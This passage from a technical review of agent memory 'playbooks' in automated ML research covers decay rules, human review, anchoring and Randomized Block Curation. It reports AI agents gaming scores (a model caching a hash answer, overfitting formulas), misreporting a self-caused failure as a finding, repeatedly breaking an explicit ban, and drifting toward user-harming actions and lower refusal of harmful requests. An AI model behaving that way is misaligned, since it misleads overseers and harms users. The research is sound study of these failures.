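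When a new result conflicts with an entry, the Strategist should mark the entry as disputed and cite both experiments. Otherwise the Strategist may keep whichever result sounds more convincing, and later agents won't know the entry was in doubt. If a direct comparison then refutes the entry, it should stay in the records marked "refuted", so that another agent doesn't derive it again from the same debriefs.

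In ADE, each plan cites the findings that led to it, so if a finding is refuted, a program can list every plan that relied on it. A person or agent can then review the conclusions of the experiments run under those plans. Without the citations, someone would have to read the whole log to find the affected plans.

Warnings about software take less work to check. If an entry includes the version it applies to, a program can compare that with the installed version at the start of each campaign and flag any difference. An agent can then run a few lines of code to see whether the fault remains. To recheck AlphaLab's ban on CUTLASS, for example, an agent only has to test whether the library is now complete.

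### Why age is a poor guide to truth

AutoResearchClaw reduces the influence of old lessons automatically. At the end of each run, it saves lessons from repairs, changes of direction and human feedback. Each has a category, a recommended remedy, and a severity score *s* between 0 and 1. A new run retrieves lessons by category and ranks them by weight:

*w* = *s* · exp(−ln 2 · Δ*t* / *T*½)

Here Δ*t* is the lesson's age and *T*½ is its half-life, which is 30 days by default. A lesson with a severity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60. A new lesson with a severity of 0.3 would then rank above it.

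All weights fall at the same rate, so lessons already in the store keep their order, and an old lesson drops in rank only when newer ones enter above it. The rule has almost no effect within a single campaign, because a weight falls by less than 4% over 40 hours. It matters mainly to a team that carries lessons from one campaign to the next.

Because this rule needs no experiments, it weakens even false warnings that nobody tests, which few other mechanisms do. For software faults, a warning's age is also a rough substitute for a missing version number, because an old warning is more likely to predate an update.

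But a lesson doesn't become less true at a steady rate. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix will always scale rows, yet after a year the weight of an entry about this would have fallen from 0.8 to less than 0.0002. A warning about a PyTorch bug can become false on the day of an upgrade and still have nearly its full weight. A false conclusion from yesterday's experiment ranks above an equally severe lesson that ten experiments have confirmed over several months. Severity doesn't correct this, because it doesn't measure the strength of the evidence.

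A better rule would measure an entry's age from the last time an experiment confirmed it. It would use age only to decide which entries to retest first, and the results of the retest to decide which to keep. Entries about software would expire when the version changes, however old they are.

### The Supervisor and human checks

When more than 40% of recent experiments fail, AlphaLab's Supervisor reads the error logs, looks for a common cause, and adds a correction to domain_knowledge.md. It saves each change and the reason for it in git, a version-control system, so a person can see when and why an instruction appeared and can undo it.

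In the traffic campaign, two experiments failed because the Workers had given the data's location as a path relative to the current folder, and the cluster started their programs from a different folder. The Supervisor added an instruction to use the full path, and later experiments found the data. It fixed the mismatched inputs in the kernel campaign the same way.

The Supervisor can also intervene too late. It repaired the indentation error in GPT-5.2's language-model harness and added a note about testing the file, but by then the failures had used up the rest of the budget. Its trigger also counts only failures, so it doesn't step in when experiments finish normally but produce wrong scores.

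A person needs to look for those, and a convenient time is after every 15 analysed experiments, when AlphaLab's Reporter lists suspicious scores. The reviewer can compare the current playbook with the previous version, pick the new entries that will affect the most experiments, and open the log for each. Hogan and colleagues suggest that even brief guidance, such as telling the agents to stop trying convolution kernels, can speed up a campaign considerably, but they haven't tested this in a controlled experiment.

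Liu and colleagues compared seven levels of human involvement on ten machine-learning topics. Human help at a few important decisions led to better papers than either full autonomy or approval of every step. Because the test measured the quality of finished papers, it gives only indirect support for checking a few influential playbook entries closely instead of approving every line.

Recent models are not yet good enough to replace this reviewer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that tried tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

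A capable model can miss a flaw in its own experiment, as happened in an earlier round of these tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

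In a research campaign, that finding would have gone into the playbook supported by a real experiment and a correct percentage. A program could have checked the 22% against the log and found no error. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to check why the answers were empty, and GPT-6 Astra had already settled on its own explanation. A fresh agent that sees the raw output first is more likely to check, as is a person who reads a few of the failed runs.

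### One warning before and after correction

Opus 4.6's language-model playbook contained this warning: "≥14 layers: Too deep for 20-minute budget". The campaign's results include these networks:

| Layers × width | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 768 | 1.128 | 57,000 |
| 10 × 752 | 0.758 | 163,000 |
| 12 × 672 | 0.762 | 168,000 |
| 16 × 640 | 0.782 | 141,000 |
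| 20 × 576 | 1.126 | 95,000 |
| 24 × 512 | 1.130 | 38,000 |

The 16-layer network was only 0.024 behind the best, less than the noise of about 0.05. The networks with 20 and 24 layers did much worse, but so did the one with 8, and the three scores are within 0.004 of one another. These three probably shared some other problem, such as an early version of the training procedure or competition for the processors. The 8-layer network ran at 57,000 tokens a second and should have been much faster.

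A corrected record would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Networks with 20 and 24 layers scored far worse than the best networks with 10 and 12; cause unknown |
| Source experiments | The 20 × 576 and 24 × 512 runs, compared with 10 × 752 and 12 × 672 (add their numbers from the log) |
| Repeats | One run of each |
| Effect | About 0.37 bits per byte; noise is about 0.05 |
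| Scope | Under 100 million parameters, 20 minutes on one H100 |
| Evidence against depth as the cause | 8 layers scored 1.128; 16 layers scored 0.782 |
| Would refute the claim | A 20-layer network that scores below 0.81 with the best network's training procedure and a processor to itself |
| Status | Provisional; retest before cancelling deep networks |

The version in the agents' prompts could then read: "20 and 24 layers scored about 1.13 in single 20-minute runs, but so did 8 layers. 16 layers reached 0.782. Don't rule out deep networks until someone repeats the 20-layer run."

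## When agents follow the playbook too closely or ignore it

A campaign can go wrong even if its playbook has no false entries, because agents can misuse it. An agent may take a true finding as a reason to stop looking for anything better, or read a clear instruction and do the opposite.

### How Opus 4.6 settled on one network

In the traffic campaign that Hogan and colleagues ran with Opus 4.6, the Strategist began by proposing five kinds of network, including the TFT and the iTransformer. After about ten experiments, the best TFT had an error of about 0.0226, and PatchTST, another transformer network, had an error of about 0.0227. The Strategist recorded the TFT in the playbook as "the clear winner". From experiment 15, it used almost all the remaining budget on TFTs and corrections to their forecasts, and no Worker ran an iTransformer.

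A lead of 0.0001 is less than half a percent, so the evidence for choosing the TFT was weak at that point. The entry looked better supported after tuning cut the TFT's error by another 5%, to 0.02142. But the other networks never got the same tuning, so nobody knows how much PatchTST would have improved.

The 14 failed experiments on post-processing included averages of several models and a scheme that picked the best of five models for each sensor. Such methods produced five of the campaign's ten best results, with errors between 0.02162 and 0.02213. None beat the best single TFT, but each came close enough to make another attempt look reasonable.

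Whether the early commitment did any harm depends on which of the paper's figures is right. In the main results, GPT-5.2's best iTransformer has an error of 0.02204, which makes Opus 4.6's TFT 2.8% better. But an appendix lists an error of 0.01837 for GPT-5.2's iTransformer with per-horizon calibration, which would be 14% better than the TFT. The tables of traffic results don't include that figure, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its playbook that calibration pushed the error "below 0.023", an odd way to describe 0.018. The appendix labels the figure a full-evaluation result, but it could have come from a trial run, since that campaign's leaderboard mixed the two. The main results are safer to rely on, and in those Opus 4.6 committed early and still had the lower error.

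A Strategist can also commit too little. Hogan and colleagues describe two of GPT-5.2's five repeated language-model campaigns as scattered, because the Strategist never settled on a productive kind of network. Those two finished behind the best two, but Hogan and colleagues don't describe the worst campaign as scattered. Luck may therefore explain more of the difference than lack of focus does.

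### When a past success narrows the search

A finding from an earlier problem can narrow an agent's search before it runs its first experiment. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests of insight cards, Sonnet 4.6 had to forecast readings from an electricity transformer. It had 21 cards from earlier tasks in the series and concluded that they described "this exact dataset" and that the best known result on it was a seasonal forecast with a correction, with an error of 0.837. The new data had the same layout but came from a different transformer.

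With relevant cards, Sonnet built another correction model and had a valid forecast after 9.2 minutes, with an error of 0.588. With 21 cards about other problems, it took 21.4 minutes but tried a wider range of models and reached an error of 0.543. With no cards, it reached 0.538. The relevant cards saved 12 minutes compared with the unrelated ones, but made the final forecast about 9% worse than having no cards.

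Nothing in this case suggests that the cards were wrong about the old data. But errors on different datasets aren't comparable, so Sonnet couldn't use the 0.837 to judge whether a correction model suited the new data. A list of the alternatives an agent had tried on the old data, with their scores, would have been more useful. Qin and colleagues chose this case because it is easy to follow, and it includes only one run per condition, so it doesn't show how often anchoring happens.

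Advice about how to work can also narrow a search. In the first of three competition-style tasks, Opus 5 began by cross-validating five models and ran out of time before submitting anything. It then wrote itself a sensible rule to save a valid answer within about three minutes, before any tuning, and to limit the size of later experiments. On the next task, it trained a small model on part of the data and scored 0.978, where 1 is perfect. A fresh agent combined 11 neural networks and scored 0.998. Over the two tasks after Opus 5 wrote the rule, it made 4 valid submissions and fresh agents made 15.

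The rule probably doesn't explain all of this, because other jobs were competing for the same machine. Opus 5's search efficiency on that task was 85 points below the fresh agent's, so its first good answer almost certainly came near the deadline. If so, Opus 5 broke its own three-minute rule by a wide margin.

An agent can even anchor on results that its own records show to be poor. In *When Rules Learn*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that improves a search engine for Chinese court cases by writing rules for rewording queries, such as adding synonyms for legal terms. At each of up to 500 steps, the agent has all earlier scores in its prompt and can create a rule, test a combination of rules, or remove a rule. It usually planned a new test as a small change to an earlier combination.

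In one of five runs with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the agent kept building on combinations that had scored worse than the single human-written rule it started with. The model could write better rules than that one, but the agent didn't use them well. With the larger gpt-oss-120b, the agent built on stronger combinations as each of the five runs went on. The system barred the agent from testing the same combination twice, but the agent could still keep testing variations on a bad one. A more direct remedy would be to have a program choose which combination to build on from the few that scored best.

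### Instructions that agents ignore

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested whether agents rely on their stored experience by altering it and observing whether their behaviour changed. The agents consistently relied on raw records of earlier attempts but often overlooked or misinterpreted condensed summaries. The paper attributes this to vague summaries, biases in how models process the text, and tasks that a model can already do from its training. Playbooks consist of condensed summaries, so agents may overlook or misinterpret them too.

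Being specific isn't always enough, though. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, the ban on training for 100 epochs gave the reason (overfitting) and included the words "do not re-test", but the agent broke it at least six times. The agent justified the repeats by arguing that the context had changed. That argument is sometimes good, since a larger dataset can make longer training safe, but an agent can use it against any prohibition because something has always changed since the last run.

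The same problem was much more serious in Amazon's other system, because each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training scripts, and a reviewing agent described faults for it to correct. In one campaign, Sonnet put the same prohibited file operation back into the script six times over four attempts before any training run finished. The reviewer also returned unreadable output 14 times in a row.

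The team replaced the reviewer with a Code Fixer, an Opus 4.6 agent that edits the script directly before it runs. On its first use, it corrected 14 faults, including one that would have run a job meant for eight processors on a single processor for more than ten hours. Amazon's cheaper system instead undoes a change automatically after it causes a failure, which makes sense when a failed experiment costs a few dollars.

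A written prohibition makes an action less likely, while a check in code can prevent it every time. For the 100-epoch rule, a few lines of code could read the number of epochs from each configuration and block any run that breaks the rule. The Code Fixer falls between the two, because it acts on the script directly but is also a language model and can miss things.

But code enforces a mistaken prohibition as strictly as a correct one. If someone had turned Opus 4.6's warning against networks of 14 or more layers into a check, no later agent could have tested it. Code is therefore best for blocking actions that can never produce a useful result, such as editing the harness or starting a job with the wrong data path. Research findings should stay in text. If an agent wants to go against one, the system can require it to state what has changed and count the experiment against a fixed allowance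 for retests.

Some instructions are hard to enforce either way because they require judgement. Tao and colleagues told their agent to keep about six active rules but to be very cautious about removing any. Qwen3-4B-Thinking ended with 37.8 rules on average, while gpt-oss-120b ended with 5.8 but sometimes discarded rules that were almost as good as the best it kept. Each model mainly followed one half of the instruction. The difference matters because six rules allow 63 combinations and 38 rules allow about 275 billion. A program could have enforced the limit, but it couldn't have decided which rules deserved more testing.

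### Lessons that raise the score and defeat its purpose

An agent can also learn something true about the score that doesn't help the work. Amazon's cheaper system sorted books into a hierarchy of clusters, and its main score measured how similar the books in each cluster were. The agent found that allowing more clusters raised this score. That would be an accurate playbook entry, supported by every run, but the clusters at the deeper levels shrank to single books, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing. The team had to restrict the number of levels and add a measure of whether the clusters were usable.

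The same thing happened on a smaller scale to Kimi K3 in a formula-finding task. Using a search procedure from earlier tasks, it found a fairly simple formula within 7.3 minutes. It then kept adding terms until the formula fitted the visible data almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.9998 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). On hidden data, the simple formula scored 0.593 and the final one −1.354. Qin and colleagues point out that Kimi K3 replaced a good answer because it habitually accepted every small improvement on visible data.

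Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether past experience can make agents act against the people they serve. They gave seven models 40 situations from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with records of past actions and the rating each had received. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned high ratings but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, none of the models chose such actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply after seeing records in which patients had liked being reassured.

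Shao and colleagues wrote those records themselves, so the result doesn't show how often agents would accumulate such a memory. In another test, they let an agent on Qwen2.5-72B build up its own memory over 100 simulated customer conversations. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. It had made a policy out of one lucky result, and a research agent can make the same mistake with a single good run.

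Ordinary technical lessons can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. It then distilled strategies from three rounds of fixing software bugs. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in seven models whose experience came entirely from harmless tasks. All seven carried out more harmful requests on each of three tests. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that four of the models carried out.

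| Model | Before gaining experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |

The content of the experience therefore caused the increase in unsafe responses, and retrieving more entries made the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues explain that agents learn from completed tasks how to proceed, but rarely when to stop. Part of the increase came from greater competence. In tests with household tasks, 18 to 39% of the newly unsafe responses occurred because the experience had corrected the agent's output format, so it could finish tasks it used to fail. Adding records of refusals to the memory reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

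Neither study involved a research campaign. But a playbook is also a collection of ways to get things done, and its entries are kept because they improved a score. A team that gives its agents a long playbook should repeat any safety tests with the playbook in the prompt, because results for the model without it may no longer apply. The playbook should also state what the score is for and which ways of raising it don't count.

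### Remedies and their costs

Most of the proposed remedies for a narrow search have had little testing.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve experiments for neglected methods | Perhaps 5 of 50 experiments | Hogan and colleagues recommend it but haven't tested it |
| Run some experiments without the playbook | Agents repeat known mistakes | A few individual cases |
| Run campaigns with several models | $120 to $200 in model calls for each extra campaign | Side-by-side campaigns, with no control |
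| Let prohibitions expire | At least one experiment for each expired prohibition | None from these systems |
| Call in a critic when progress stops | An occasional model call | Before-and-after results at Amazon |
| Tell agents that memories are only for reference | One or two sentences in the prompt | Controlled test, partial success |

Opus 4.6's traffic campaign could have reserved five experiments for little-tested methods without losing any improvement, by taking them from the 14 that failed to improve the score. A program has to enforce the reserve, because a Strategist whose playbook favours one method may otherwise use those experiments on minor variations of it. For instance, the program could accept only methods that have had fewer than two full runs. The comparison must also allow for the new method's lack of tuning. An untuned iTransformer that scored 0.0225 would have looked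 like a failure next to the tuned TFT at 0.0214, but it would have beaten the TFT's score from early in the campaign.

Running some experiments without the playbook gives agents a chance to reach different conclusions, as Sonnet 4.6 did without its cards, but those experiments would also crash more often. A compromise is to give these agents the playbook's warnings about software and hardware but withhold its conclusions about which methods work.

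Using several models has the strongest support, since Hogan and colleagues found that different models reached different solutions on every problem. The benefit varied a good deal, though. On the traffic problem, the two campaigns cost about $380 together, and by the main results the best forecast was the one Opus 4.6 found alone. A second model helped more in the kernel campaigns. GPT-5.2's kernel for layer normalization ran 11.2 times as fast as the compiled code, compared with 2.3 times for Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead on two other operations, so a user could keep the faster kernel for each. But a second campaign with the same model also gives a second chance to find a better solution, and Hogan and colleagues didn't compare the two options. In either case, the campaigns should keep separate playbooks until they finish, or an approach that one campaign favours early may spread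 to the others.

Amazon's more expensive system included a critic, an agent running on Opus 4.6 that stepped in only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments. The critic wrote a few sentences suggesting a different direction, and the system deleted them after the next success so that the advice couldn't become permanent. In one case, the critic wrote that the problem was how the books were represented, not the model. Over the next three experiments, the share of customers' next purchases that appeared among the six suggestions rose from 5.48% to 5.98%. The gain may have had other causes, since there was no parallel run without the critic.

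The 8% threshold would not suit every campaign. Opus 4.6's traffic error fell by only about 5% after experiment 10, so a critic using that threshold would have intervened constantly. At Amazon, the critic reacted to noise when it checked after three experiments and wasted computing time when it waited for eight.

The simplest remedy is also the best tested. Shao and colleagues added an instruction that memories were "for reference only" and that the agent must decide independently. The average rate of harmful choices in the 40 situations fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In a research campaign, the same instruction would let an agent disregard the warning about 100 epochs, so it should apply to conclusions about methods and not to operational rules.

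Human supervision can replace some of these measures. Hogan and colleagues estimate that about one campaign in five would benefit from a person redirecting the Strategist. Based on experience, they suggest a brief check every 15 to 20 experiments.

If prohibitions expired, agents could try rejected methods again without anyone having to remember them. The right interval depends on how much computing time a failed retest would waste. In Amazon's faster system, retesting a method takes between 6 and 52 minutes, so a prohibition could reasonably lapse whenever the data or the model changes. In the other system, a retest can occupy several processors for 19 hours, so it makes more sense to try the method on a small sample first.

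## Testing which parts of a playbook help

Retesting an entry shows whether it is true, but a true entry can still distract an agent or anchor it on an old success. A team therefore also needs to know whether its agents do better with the entry in their prompts. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (October 2026), Pham, Nguyen and colleagues measured this by switching parts of playbooks on and off at random and comparing how well the agents did.

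### One procedure, good and bad playbooks

The researchers studied ACE, which adds entries one by one, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites the whole document. The tasks came from AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The open models were Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B. For each combination, the model wrote three playbooks from the same training tasks, with little changed except the order of the tasks. They then tested each playbook on new tasks.

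With Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld, agents scored 78.4 out of 100 without a playbook. With three playbooks that ACE had written from detailed test results, they scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0. When ACE had only pass-or-fail results to work from, all three playbooks it wrote lowered the score, the worst by 69.6 points. On ALFWorld, the same model's first playbook raised the score from 74.9 to 97.5. Retesting a playbook never changed its score by more than 5.0 points, so test noise can't explain differences this large.

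Dynamic Cheatsheet was unstable too. On WebShop with Qwen3.5-9B, one of its playbooks scored 13.2 points higher than using no playbook, and another scored 14.0 points lower. A good result with one playbook is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the same model writes both in the same way.

### The harmful rule that looked careful

As a safeguard, ACE has the model tag entries as helpful or harmful after each attempt. On AppWorld, an agent ends every task with the command complete_task, which can include an answer. One entry was an instruction to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument". But many tasks expect no answer, and giving one makes the attempt fail.

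The model tagged this entry as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. The entry belonged to a group of 14 similar entries. With the group in the prompt, agents gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks where they should have given none, compared with 37.5% without it. After adjusting for task difficulty, Pham and colleagues estimated that the group lowered the success rate by 31.8 percentage points.

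The tags failed because the model only saw attempts made with the entry in the prompt. It could check that an agent had followed the rule, but not what would have happened without it. Since every task ends with complete_task, the rule collected tags on every kind of task. Across 81 groups of entries, the correlation between helpful tags and measured effects was only 0.21. Keeping only the entries with the best tags did not remove the harm in three of the four cases where ACE's first playbook was harmful.

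The tags were sometimes right. Qwen3.5-9B gave mostly "harmful" tags to a group of WebShop entries that made agents buy less often, and those entries did lower the score. But ACE never removes an entry, so the agents kept reading them. Better feedback prevented some of the damage. When the model could see which tests had failed, it never wrote the rule about answers. In a research campaign, a Worker that sees only "run failed" may invent a similar rule to satisfy a check that doesn't exist.

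### How Randomized Block Curation works

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose is **Randomized Block Curation** (RBC). It starts once the playbooks are written and has five steps:

1. A program sorts a playbook's entries by meaning into eight blocks, each roughly on one topic.
2. For every attempt at a practice task, the program includes each block with probability ½, independently of the others.
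3. It estimates each block's effect by comparing the attempts that had the block with those that didn't, allowing for some tasks being harder than others.
4. It keeps the blocks with a positive effect, largest first, until the new playbook reaches 40% of the old one's length.
5. It does this for all three playbooks, then tests seven candidates on new attempts at the practice tasks: the three shortened playbooks, the three originals and no playbook. The candidate with the highest score goes into use.

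The practice tasks are separate from the final evaluation tasks. These steps don't use a language model as a judge, because the program needs only the scores.

A block may help more or less depending on which others are in the prompt, so RBC estimates its average gain over all combinations of the rest. If *V*(*T*) is the average score when agents receive the blocks in *T*, the effect of block *j* is

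θⱼ = average over *T* of [*V*(*T* with *j*) − *V*(*T*)]

where *T* runs over every combination of the other blocks. A playbook with only two blocks, A and B, shows how this works. Suppose the average scores are:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 54 | 50 |
| With A | 62 | 54 |

Adding A raises the score by 8 points without B and by 4 with B, so its average effect is +6. Adding B lowers the score by 4 points without A and by 8 with A, so its average effect is −6. RBC keeps A and drops B, and the agents score 62.

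In this example, agents get the same score with the whole playbook as without it, 54. An ordinary ablation would show no difference, so the team might abandon the playbook even though half of it raises the score by 8 points.

Averaging can also hide a conflict between two parts. Suppose A and B each raise the score to 62 alone, but contradict each other and reach only 56 together. Each has an average effect of +1, so RBC would keep both and score 56. The last step, which compares the shortened playbook with the alternatives, is a partial safeguard, but it wouldn't find that A alone scores higher.

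### How many attempts a measurement needs

With *n* attempts, about *n*/2 include a given block and *n*/2 don't. If scores on the same task vary with standard deviation σ, each of the two averages has a variance of σ² / (*n*/2), and the difference between them has a variance of

2σ²/*n* + 2σ²/*n* = 4σ²/*n*

With σ = 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and *n* = 400, the variance of the estimated effect is 0.0016. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.04, or 4 points out of 100. A block with a true effect of +6 points would then appear harmful about 7% of the time.

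The same 400 attempts measure the effects of all eight blocks at once. Removing one block at a time would take 1,800 attempts to reach the same precision, because each attempt would help measure only one or two effects.

Single entries are much harder to measure because their effects are usually small. Measuring a half-point effect with a standard error of a quarter of a point would take about 102,000 attempts. In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed individual skills, which are short written instructions, from an agent's collection. With 314 questions, each asked with and without the skill, they could measure its effect only to within about 4 points. The effects also depended on the other skills. One skill was worth 8.4 points in the full collection but only 1.8 after they removed a related one.

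Occasionally, an entry matters so much that a few runs are enough to show its effect. In the simulated island world, an agent can make new building blocks by throwing a rock hard enough to break it. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this technique from the agent's files and tested it with five one-hour runs per goal. The world supplies enough blocks for two towers. The agent built six on average with its files intact and two without the technique, while its scores on three other goals didn't change.

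Testing entries in blocks makes the measurement practical but doesn't show the effect of each entry. Keeping or deleting whole blocks can therefore leave false entries in the playbook and remove good ones. A person should read the entries in the worst block before anyone deletes them.

### What the measurements gained

Pham and colleagues compared RBC with simpler ways of deciding what to put in the prompt. The table gives average scores over 19 combinations of memory system, model, benchmark and feedback.

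| What the agents received | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| The whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Entries the system itself rated best | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| The best blocks of one playbook | 61.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| The best of three whole playbooks or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| Full RBC | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

For a team with a single ACE playbook, choosing blocks by their measured effect gave a score about 11 points higher than choosing entries by the system's own ratings. The effect has to be measured with the task's real score. When Pham and colleagues instead used a language model to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, the resulting playbooks failed in both of the AppWorld cases they report.

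Blocks were less useful with Dynamic Cheatsheet because the model rewrites the whole document, which then doesn't separate easily into independent parts. RBC ended up using an unshortened playbook in seven of the eight cases.

### Choosing among whole playbooks

The fifth row of the table is the most serious challenge to RBC, because its rule skips the blocks altogether and scores only half a point lower. The rule comes from *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026). The paper's system, RSEA, repeatedly rewrites its strategy, skills and playbook, and scores each new version on tasks that it didn't use for the rewriting. If the new version does at least as well as the current one, the next rewrite starts from it. RSEA saves a version for final use only if it beats the best score so far, starting with the score of an agent with no playbook. If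 no version beats that score, the agent works without one.

This happened on WebShop, where every version did worse on the separate tasks. RSEA returned an empty playbook and scored 0.437, about the same as the plain agent's 0.429. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no such check, scored 0.136 with the same model, Qwen3-30B.

Nguyen and colleagues also let RSEA choose between playbook versions using the same tasks it had learned from. The chosen version scored 100% on those tasks but only 66.7% on new ones, so a high score on the learning tasks shouldn't be trusted. When RSEA chose using separate tasks, the score was 67.3%, compared with 63.6% for the plain agent. That small gain over 66.7% doesn't show that checking on separate tasks improved the playbook much. The tasks for writing and checking the playbook came from a pool of only 30, so a version could easily be chosen by luck.

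A check on the whole playbook can't detect a harmful part. It would accept a new version that gained 8 points from one block and lost 4 from another, and the harmful block would stay. Zhao and colleagues give an example from another system, which accepted a new skill because the overall score had risen by 0.006. When they measured the skill separately, they found no benefit.

Pham and colleagues applied RSEA's simpler rule to the same three playbooks as RBC. Most of RBC's gain over using a single whole playbook came from having several playbooks and testing them, which the simpler rule does too. The simpler rule also uses fewer tokens. With ACE, RBC used 1,162 million tokens to write and test three playbooks per case, and the simpler rule used 814 million. At similar token use, RBC with two playbooks scored 65.7 and the simpler rule with three scored 66.1. However, RBC makes later prompts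 shorter. With ACE, it kept 60% of the average playbook's length, and the simpler rule kept 78%.

The blocks became more useful as playbooks grew. In nine ACE cases, the model went over its training tasks up to ten times, which made some playbooks more than twice as long. RBC then averaged 70.8, compared with 67.7 for the simpler rule and 58.5 for the whole playbooks. With Qwen3.8-27B and detailed feedback on AppWorld, the simpler rule could do no better than working without a playbook, which scored 78.4. RBC reached 84.9 with less than a third of the average playbook. In the three cases where a whole playbook was best, the two methods picked the same one.

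RSEA's rule is a sensible starting point for a short playbook because it needs fewer runs. Measuring blocks is worth the extra runs when an append-only playbook is long, or when every whole version does harm.

### What a measured effect can miss

How well RBC chooses depends on its practice tasks. With ACE, it never scored more than 0.8 points below using no playbook. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, it lost 7.1 points in one AppWorld case, probably because the practice tasks there differed from the final ones. In theory, the last step guarantees that the choice falls only so far below the best candidate, but with 171 attempts per candidate that margin is about 26 points, too loose to rely on.

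RBC also rewards lessons that raise the score without improving the work, like the one about Amazon's book clusters. In *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote lessons from one research task and used them on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a trick called "semantic mocking" from its first task. Its next task was to make the SHA-256 hash function faster, but it instead stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it when the timer started. Its best score rose by 0.620 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the function was no faster. A person should therefore read the blocks with the largest gains as carefully as those with the largest losses.

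A block with no measurable effect may contain entries that cancel out, or the agents may have ignored it. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tried to distinguish these cases using the records of 8,000 attempts to fix real software bugs. Three memory systems left the success rate within 0.4 points of an agent without memory. A language model then read each record and judged what the agent had done with each memory. Most of the memories were irrelevant, and agents left 51 to 80% of the relevant ones unused. The final result did not always reflect a memory's effect. Of the attempts in which a memory had helped, 23.2% still failed, and 5 of the 16 in which one had done harm still succeeded. The model's judgements are not measured effects, but the method needs no new experiments, so a team could apply it to the log of a finished campaign.

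Adding or removing an entry also changes the prompt's length and can move other entries. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested single memories by asking a model the same question with and without them. Moving a memory within the prompt, without changing its text, changed 10% of their verdicts on whether it had helped, hurt or made no difference. Length also matters, so *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) describes replacing a removed section with filler of the same length. That comparison is the right one for finding out whether the content helps, but RBC's simpler comparison is better for deciding whether to keep a block, because that decision should include the effect of a longer prompt.

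### The price of 400 campaigns

Pham and colleagues tested three open models on short tasks with playbooks that no longer changed. They didn't test larger proprietary models or research campaigns, and none of the other works randomised the entries of a research playbook. The estimates below are inferred from published prices and variances, not measured.

The most direct test would treat a whole AlphaLab campaign as one attempt. Each campaign would start with a random selection of blocks from an earlier playbook, and its best score would be the result. Hogan and colleagues report spending $150 to $200 on model calls per campaign, so 400 campaigns would cost $60,000 to $80,000. At 40 hours each, they would occupy one four-processor machine for almost two years. Reusing the exploration notes and the harness, as in AlphaLab's repeated runs, would lower the total cost to between $20,000 and $28,000.

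Even 400 campaigns might be too few. With AlphaLab's spread of 0.025 bits per byte between runs, the standard error of a block's effect would be 2 × 0.025 / √400 = 0.0025. Suppose the whole playbook improves the score by 0.024, the gap in AlphaLab's single ablation, and its eight blocks contribute equally. Each block then improves the score by 0.003, barely more than the standard error. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would take about 2,200 campaigns, compared with about 200 for an effect of 0.01.

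RSEA's rule would be more realistic at this scale. Five campaigns with each of three playbooks and five with none would cost $3,000 to $4,000. They would reliably detect only differences of about 0.044 bits per byte or more, but that might be enough to identify a playbook as bad as the worst ones from ACE.

The cost of research with a single agent depends heavily on the model. On 36 research tasks in the summer of 2026, Li and colleagues paid an average of $3.90 per run for LongCat-2.0 and $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. At those prices, 400 runs would cost about $1,600 with LongCat-2.0 and $36,000 with Claude Opus 4.7.

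### Randomising inside a campaign

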